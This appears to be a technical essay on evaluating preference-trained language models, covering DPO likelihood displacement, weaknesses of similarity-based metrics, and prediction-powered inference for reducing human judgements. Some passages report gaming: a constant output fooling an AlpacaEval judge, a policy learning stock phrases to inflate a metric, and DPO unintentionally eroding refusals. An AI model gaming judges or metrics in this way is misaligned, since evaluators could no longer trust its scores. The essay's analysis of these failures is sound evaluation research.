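"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" trained models on groups of 512 answer pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen answers' likelihood fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the fall.

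A safety experiment shows how harmful likelihood displacement can be. Researchers trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using the models' own answers. For over 70% of prompts, both the chosen and the rejected answer were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

Neither family of metrics would reliably detect this problem on the same pairs. Ranking accuracy would show only which refusal the model assigns a higher probability. SaferHit could count a harmful answer as a hit, because both candidates are usually refusals. The judge in the experiment detected the problem because it evaluated the model's new answers.

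Displacement is often harmless, however. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it moved to "yes" and to "Yes" with a space in front, a change users would hardly notice. DPO also generally improves models' answers, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in ordinary instruction training. A fall in the chosen answers' likelihood is therefore a reason to read samples, but it doesn't prove that the policy has become worse.

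Later work confirms that the effect is common but disagrees about the cause and the remedy. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of chosen answers fell on a test set as well as on the training pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to the lack of any constraint on the pair's total probability and adds a loss term to conserve that total. Razin and colleagues instead discard pairs with similar answers, which left only 5% of the data in the safety experiment. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and reports better results from changing how training uses them.

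*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) warns that a better preference margin doesn't imply healthy answer probabilities. Anyone who reports ranking accuracy or a margin should therefore also report how much the chosen answers' log-likelihood changed.

### Good answers that match badly, bad answers that match well

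PrefHit's failures come from the matching. In the earlier example about requesting a web address in Python, a working answer would probably get a PrefHit@1 of 0 because it uses the same library as a candidate with only 12 votes. An answer better than every candidate in the pool can also get a 0 this way.

The best available evidence that models now outperform references comes from translation, where annotators in the WMT evaluation campaigns marked errors in both the human reference translations and the systems' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compares the results over three years. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, a human reference ranked first in none of the three pairs, and the best references came second, sixth and eighth. Across all three years, 19% to 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on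 the language pair.

Forum answers may have aged differently from these translations. Yang and colleagues collected theirs up to May 2024, so the pools include nothing written in response to later software. The age of the pools matters more for stronger models, which should more often write something better than every candidate.

Suppose a weaker model's answer is closest to the best of five candidates on 40% of prompts. A stronger model beats all five candidates on half the prompts. On that half, the candidate closest to its answer is effectively random, so it is the best one 20% of the time. On the other half, the closest candidate is the best one 50% of the time. The stronger model's PrefHit@1 is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%, below the weaker model's 40%. An evaluator can check for this problem by having a judge compare each model's answers with the best-ranked candidates. If a model wins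 most of those comparisons, distance from the candidates no longer indicates a worse answer.

The opposite error occurs when a wrong answer is worded like the best answer. If the best candidate says that a backup command copies files and doesn't delete the originals, an answer that says it copies files and deletes the originals will probably match it. PrefHit@1 counts this as a hit, although a user who follows the answer could lose their files.

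Kim and colleagues tested how well automatic metrics detect such changes. They kept each machine translation fixed, altered the human reference, and measured the change in score. The table shows the average drop in score for three metrics, each on its own scale. BERTScore compares embeddings, while XCOMET and MetricX are newer metrics trained on human error annotations.

| Change to the reference | BERTScore | XCOMET | MetricX |
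|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.094 | 0.326 | 8.10 |
| Added or removed negation | 0.011 | 0.073 | 1.16 |

All three were several times more sensitive to typing errors than to a reversed meaning, partly because the typing errors affected 30% to 90% of the reference and the negation only a word or two. But a reader can understand the sentence despite the typing errors, whereas the negation makes it false. BERTScore scored the correct reference higher in 95% of the negation cases, so it does detect the change. In a candidate pool, though, a difference of 0.011 would rarely make another candidate the nearest.

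The paper puts more emphasis on swapped names, which it calls a blind spot of every metric. Those results need more caution because chrF, a measure of character overlap with a maximum of 100, rose by 43 points on average after the swap. Replacing one name with another should hardly raise the overlap, so the altered references probably differed from the originals in other ways.

Good answers can also differ from each other, so a model may be scored a miss at $k=1$ for a solution that a judge would call a tie with the top-ranked one. *References Matter* (2025) found the same problem in summarization. People wrote quite different summaries of the same text, and using a different person's summary as the reference changed the scores and sometimes the ranking of the models. Metrics based more on meaning gave more stable rankings.

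*Mind the Style Gap* (2025) reports a related result for rewriting text in another style. A good rewrite can differ from the reference rewrite, and on two datasets, metrics that compared the output with a reference agreed less with human ratings than metrics that compared it with the original text.

Similarity to reference answers can still reflect human preferences. *BLEUBERI* (2025) had language models write reference answers to ordinary instructions, then used BLEU to compare other answers with them. BLEU's agreement with human preferences was close to that of the best reward models, and it improved with more references and when stronger models wrote them.

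That result is better evidence for using fresh, strong references than for using PrefHit. BLEU gives credit for overlap with any of the references, so adding a second good answer helps a model that writes something similar. In PrefHit@1, a second good answer can turn a hit into a miss, because only the top-ranked candidate counts. Using $k=2$ avoids this when exactly two candidates are good, but the number of good candidates will vary by prompt.

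### When the metric becomes the target

These errors become more harmful when developers use the metric to choose or train a model. Suppose a developer has 50 models, the metric correlates with quality at 0.7, and both are roughly normally distributed. The model with the highest score will on average be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on the metric, but only about 1.6 above it on quality. Choosing that model is still much better than choosing at random, but its score overstates its quality.

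Training on a metric can create new errors, while selecting among those 50 models can exploit only the errors already present. If a developer used PrefHit as a reward, the policy could learn stock phrases that bring its answers closer to typical top-ranked candidates, whether or not they help the user. Training on ranking accuracy would optimize only the likelihoods of fixed candidates, so the policy could still write something like d. After such training, the 0.7 correlation measured beforehand might no longer hold.

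Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, separate agreement with human ratings from resistance to manipulation. They propose three tests of a metric:

- Its scores should correlate with human ratings of ordinary answers.
- Its scores should fall when somebody removes or corrupts useful information, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict of a review.
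- Its scores shouldn't rise when somebody changes an answer without adding information, for example by rephrasing it or appending empty sentences.

Across peer review, summarization and question answering, model judges correlated best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. A high correlation with win rates is therefore not enough to justify using a metric as a training target.

An evaluator could apply the same tests to PrefHit by editing a few hundred generated answers and embedding them again. Xu and colleagues let a metric pass the manipulation test if its scores don't rise significantly. With few answers, a real rise could go undetected, so a confidence interval for the change is more informative than a pass.

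Their own metrics estimate mutual information, which measures how much one text tells us about another. Let $X$ be an answer, $Y$ a reference, and $X'$ a rewritten version of $X$ by someone who hasn't seen $Y$. Then

$$I(X';Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

On average over many answers, rephrasing or padding can't increase the true mutual information. A practical metric has to estimate that quantity with a language model, and a developer could still exploit errors in the estimate. In the experiments, though, these metrics were much harder to manipulate than model judges.

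There is also evidence that optimising for similarity can work. *BLEUBERI* argues that BLEU is a surprisingly effective reward for training models to follow instructions. A simple metric with good references may be safe enough for limited training if the developer checks the result with another measure.

Training directly on the win rate doesn't guarantee a good model. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B this way on two datasets, varying $h$ and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The trained models' win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, so some had become worse. Training with the same judge that later measured the win rate didn't consistently help. They attribute the poor results mainly to the difficulty of optimisation, and recommend choosing among checkpoints by win rate rather than DPO loss.

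### Win rates can be gamed too

The case for PrefHit and ranking accuracy is stronger when the alternative is a win rate judged by a model rather than by people. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program giving the same irrelevant output to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, when the best verified model had 57.5%. People would have given that output no wins. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of how easily a current judge could be fooled. It does show that a judge that agrees well with people on ordinary answers can fail completely on unusual ones.

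The attack also succeeded despite AlpacaEval's correction for length. That correction reduces how much padding can raise a score, but it doesn't address the judge's other weaknesses.

A constant output would probably do much worse on PrefHit. It gets a hit only when the best candidate happens to be the nearest. For unrelated text, that should happen about as often as in the test with shuffled answers. Clever wording can't raise ranking accuracy, because the policy doesn't write anything. Both metrics are vulnerable to memorisation, since a developer can train directly on a public pool. Keeping some pools private reduces this risk.

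Fixed rankings are also easier to reproduce. A company can withdraw or update the model behind a judge, and then nobody can repeat the old comparison exactly. With a fixed pool, an encoder whose weights are public, and the stored answers, anyone can recompute a PrefHit score years later. They can also trace a surprising result to a particular prompt and check whether the answer, the match or the ranking caused it.

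A fixed ranking makes scores reproducible, but the ranking can still be wrong, and outdated answers can remain the standard. Evaluators can update the candidate pools and keep scores comparable if they number each version and save every model's generated answers. They can then embed the new candidates and rescore the old models with very little computation, though someone still has to rank the new pools.

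## Using a cheap metric to reduce the number of judgements

A metric can reduce the number of human judgements needed without replacing the win rate. An evaluator can have people judge responses to a random sample of prompts, compute the metric on that sample and many more prompts, and use it to correct for chance differences between the sample and the larger set. The result still estimates the win rate people would give, so errors in the metric make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

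### How the correction works

Suppose an evaluator has answers from models A and B to 2,000 prompts. People compare the answers on 200 randomly chosen prompts and prefer A's on 55%. A small language model then judges all 2,000. It picks A's answer on 57% of the prompts that people judged and on 53% of the other 1,800. A therefore seems to do slightly better on the 200 prompts than on the rest, so 55% is probably a little too high.

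Let n be the number of judged prompts and N the number of unjudged ones. On each prompt, let $s$ be the judge's result and $m$ the value of the cheap metric, here the small model's verdict. With bars for averages, the corrected win rate is

$$\hat W = \bar s_{\text{judged}} - \lambda\,\big(\bar m_{\text{judged}} - \bar m_{\text{unjudged}}\big).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much of the difference to subtract. With $\lambda = 0.45$, the estimate is 0.55 − 0.45 × 0.04 = 0.532.

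Statisticians call $m$ a control variate, meaning a quantity that is correlated with the one they want to measure and whose average they know more precisely. Prediction-powered inference is a newer name for the same correction when $m$ is a model's prediction of $s$. The original version sets $\lambda$ to 1, so the estimate is the average prediction on the unjudged prompts plus the average error of the predictions on the judged ones (0.53 − 0.02 = 0.51 in the example). A later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ from the data. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians already had equivalents of both.

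### Bias and variance

If the judged prompts are a random sample, the metric has the same expected average on judged and unjudged prompts. The difference in brackets is then zero on average, so subtracting any fixed multiple of it leaves the expected value of $\hat W$ at the true win rate. This holds even if the metric always scores A higher or is pure noise. For example, if PrefHit's encoder places B's style far from every reference answer, B gets fewer hits on both judged and unjudged prompts, and the effect cancels in the difference. A metric that ranks models in the wrong order can therefore still help reduce the number of judgements.

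The quality of the metric does affect the variance. Let $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_m$ be the standard deviations of $s$ and $m$ across prompts, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. For a fixed $\lambda$,

$$\text{Var}(\hat W) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} - \frac{2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_s\sigma_m}{n} + \lambda^2\sigma_m^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The best choice is $\lambda = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_m}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$, which gives

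$$\text{Var}(\hat W) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right).$$

With n = 200, N = 1,800 and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor in brackets is 0.775. The standard error of a 50% win rate falls from 3.5 to 3.1 percentage points, as if people had judged about 258 prompts. With $\rho = 0.2$, the factor is 0.964, a reduction of less than 4%.

A badly chosen $\lambda$ can increase the variance. If $\rho$ were 0 but the evaluator used $\lambda = 0.45$, the variance in the example would rise by 22.5%. Using half the best value keeps three quarters of the variance reduction, while using twice the best value loses all of it, so it is safer to choose $\lambda$ too small than too large.

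The reduction also depends on the number of prompts, N, being much larger than the number of judgements, n. Papers often give the reduction as $\rho^2$, which is accurate only in that case. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 and people judge 604 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, or 25% fewer than all of them. If the 805 prompts are themselves a sample of what users might ask, the result is as precise as judging 644 prompts without the metric, whereas the $\rho^2$ formula implies 805.

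### Correlation across prompts

A metric can rank models well even if it agrees only weakly with the judge on each prompt, because noise on single prompts averages out. $\rho$ can therefore be low even when the metric correlates highly with win rates across models. The correction works only if the metric indicates on which prompts A beat B.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* that ROUGE agreed well with human ratings across question-answering systems but, in the same data, had a correlation of only 0.31 with ratings of one system's individual answers. Most of the disagreement came from good answers that differed from the reference, as 56% of the distinct answers were correct yet had a ROUGE score below 0.5. Gao and colleagues report a similar mismatch for model judges, whose accuracy on single comparisons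 doesn't always predict how well they rank systems.

For PrefHit, $\rho$ is probably low. When comparing two models, the natural choice for $m$ is A's hit minus B's hit, which is 0 whenever both hit or both miss. Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which only one model gets a hit, and $a$ the share of those on which the judge prefers that model's answer. If the two models are about equal on both measures and the judge declares no ties, then

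$$\rho = (2a-1)\sqrt{d}.$$

For $d = 0.2$, this gives:

| Judge prefers the answer with the hit | ρ | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| 75% | 0.22 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 100% | 0.45 | 20% |

Even if the judge always preferred the answer with the hit, PrefHit would save at most a fifth of the judgements, because it gives no information about the other 80% of prompts. The difference between the two answers' similarities to the best candidate might save more because it varies across all prompts, but an evaluator would have to test this.

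### Measured savings

Published reductions in the number of judgements needed are mostly between 5% and 25%. Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, and used BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores as control variates. This reduced the number of judgements needed by 7% to 13%.

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) applied the method to win rates in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*. They used human comparisons from Chatbot Arena and from MT Bench, a smaller benchmark, and calculated $\rho^2$ for every pair of models with at least 100 judgements. The table gives the averages. GPT-4 gave verdicts, while the other evaluators are reward models, which scored each response. Zhou et al. converted each pair of scores into a preference probability.

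| Cheap evaluator | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

The researchers tested each fine-tuned evaluator on comparisons between a model left out of its training data and the models included in it. Fine-tuning nearly tripled Skywork's saving on Chatbot Arena, which makes it worthwhile for anyone who has old judgements and many new models to compare with the old ones. In simulations that drew repeated samples from the same data, the measured errors closely matched the predicted savings. Those simulations treated the full dataset as the truth, so the metric's average was known exactly, as it would be with a very large N.

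Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, estimated Bradley–Terry scores for 20 models instead of single win rates. They combined a few human verdicts from 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons with GPT-4o mini's verdicts on all 16,000. This increased the effective sample size by 20% to 25%, so the same precision required 17% to 20% fewer human verdicts. With other judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%.

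A newer judge won't necessarily save more human judgements. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) used GPT-5.2 to help estimate how often people preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview, a 2023 model, to its opponents in Chatbot Arena. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 72% of these comparisons. But people preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview 76% of the time, so always picking it would have agreed with them more often. The correlation between GPT-5.2's judgements and people's was only 0.18, which limits the saving to about 3%, and PPI++ improved the estimate only marginally.

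*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance when $\lambda$ is fixed at 1. The formula implies that Xu and Sun would have needed at least 50% more human judgements with this setting than if they had ignored GPT-5.2.

Xu and Sun's own method uses the cheap judge only where it is likely to agree with people. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, and that $s$ and $m$ have the same averages in both halves. The overall correlation is then 0, and no single $\lambda$ helps. If the evaluator subtracts the average from $m$ and sets the result to 0 on the second half, the correlation rises to 0.35, for a saving of up to 12.5%. Xu and Sun trained a classifier to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 would agree with people. This filter gave a lower error than PPI++ at every sample size they tried. But training the classifier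 also takes human labels, which reduces the saving if the evaluator has to collect them for this purpose.

Disagreement between people limits how many judgements any metric can save. Suppose that on each prompt 80% of people prefer the same answer, and that each model's answer is the favourite on half the prompts. A metric that always picks the favourite then has a correlation of only 0.6 with one person's verdict, so it can save at most 36% of the judgements. In Chaganty and colleagues' question-answering data, differences between raters made up nearly half of the variance, so even a perfect metric would have saved only about half of the judgements.

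Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, argue that, for frontier models, correcting a model judge in this way is at best equivalent to doubling the human data. Reaching that limit would take a $\rho$ of about 0.71, and the savings they measured were smaller.

### Cheaper judges and better-chosen prompts

Using a cheap judge on every prompt, with no human judgements, removes most of the sampling error but leaves the judge's bias. Xu and Sun's figures for agreement and correlation imply that GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview about 80.5% of the time, 4.5 points more often than people did. A sample of about 90 human judgements has a standard error of that size, so a few hundred would probably give a better estimate than GPT-5.2's verdicts on any number of prompts.

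A cheap judge can still rank models well enough if its bias is similar for all of them. Checking this takes some human judgements, which the evaluator can also use to correct for the bias.

Another approach is to estimate the cheap judge's error rates and use them to correct the win rate it reports. If the judge recognises 85% of model A's wins and 70% of its losses, a true win rate of 50% appears as 57.5%, and an evaluator who knows those rates can recover the true figure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version that uses constrained maximum likelihood. The correction magnifies mistakes in the estimated error rates, and those rates may differ between pairs of models.

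If the expensive judge is a language model, the correction is rarely worth the effort at 2026 prices. Zhou and colleagues found that small reward models could replace 13% to 23% of GPT-4's judgements, but this saves less than $100 on a comparison that costs a few hundred dollars.

A cheap judge that outputs probabilities is usually a better control variate than one that outputs only verdicts. Suppose the share of people who prefer A is 95%, 55%, 45% or 5%, each on a quarter of the prompts. A judge that outputs these exact shares reduces the number of judgements needed by up to 41%, compared with up to 25% for one that outputs only the majority preference. Li and colleagues found that one label on each of 50,000 prompts was more useful for training judges of this kind than ten labels on each of 5,000.

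An evaluator can also choose prompts more carefully. Gao and colleagues found that Arena-Hard's prompts, which an automatic pipeline filters from real user requests, always gave rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's than AlpacaEval's prompts did. However, Zhou and colleagues note that methods for picking a small representative subset of prompts were developed for benchmarks with fixed answers, such as maths problems, and may not carry over to open-ended requests.

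A safer way to choose prompts is stratified sampling, which divides them into groups and samples at random within each. If A wins 70% of programming prompts and 30% of writing prompts, and each group is half of the total, sampling the groups in proportion to their size requires 16% fewer judgements for the same precision. A metric with a $\rho$ of 0.4 can save no more than that, and stratified sampling requires only topic labels.

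### What the method requires

The judged prompts must be a random sample of the whole set. Suppose the evaluator has people judge only short prompts to save time, and A wins 60% of those but 50% overall. If the small model's win rates differ by the same 10 points between judged and unjudged prompts, a $\lambda$ of 0.45 removes only 4.5 points of the 10-point error. Annotators who skip difficult prompts cause the same problem. Boyeau and colleagues warn that non-random sampling also invalidates the confidence intervals, and they give a modified method for such cases.

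Estimating $\lambda$ also takes care, because PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than human judgements alone only as the number of judgements becomes large. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data and an unlimited number of unjudged prompts, PPI++ reduces the variance only if $\rho$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 judgements and 0.07 for 200. Win rates aren't normally distributed, but as a rough guide, using PrefHit in the first row of the earlier table with 200 judgements would leave the variance about the same.

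Mani and colleagues also show that using the same judgements to estimate both $\lambda$ and the win rate introduces a bias and can make confidence intervals too narrow. The bias is usually small, and Zhou and colleagues found it negligible in their experiments. Cross-fitting avoids it by splitting the judged prompts into two halves, estimating $\lambda$ on each half, applying it to the other, and averaging the two results. This raises the break-even correlation for 200 judgements to 0.10. A simpler solution is to fix $\lambda$ in advance, using judgements from an earlier comparison of similar models. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that adjusts its reliance on the cheap evaluator as evidence comes in, and returns to ordinary evaluation if that evaluator is too inaccurate.

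A hit rate requires a reference ranking for every prompt, including the unjudged ones. At ten minutes per prompt, people would need 333 hours to rank the candidates for 2,000 prompts. Judging the remaining 1,800 pairs of answers directly, at three minutes each, would take only 90 hours and make the correction unnecessary.

A language model could rank the 2,000 pools for about $36, and its mistakes wouldn't bias the estimated win rate. But for about $20, it could instead compare the two models' answers on all 2,000 prompts, and its verdicts would probably have a higher $\rho$ than PrefHit. So a hit rate is a sensible control variate mainly when the rankings already exist, as they do for forum questions with votes. *PRECISE* (2026) and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) apply prediction-powered inference to evaluating the rankings themselves.
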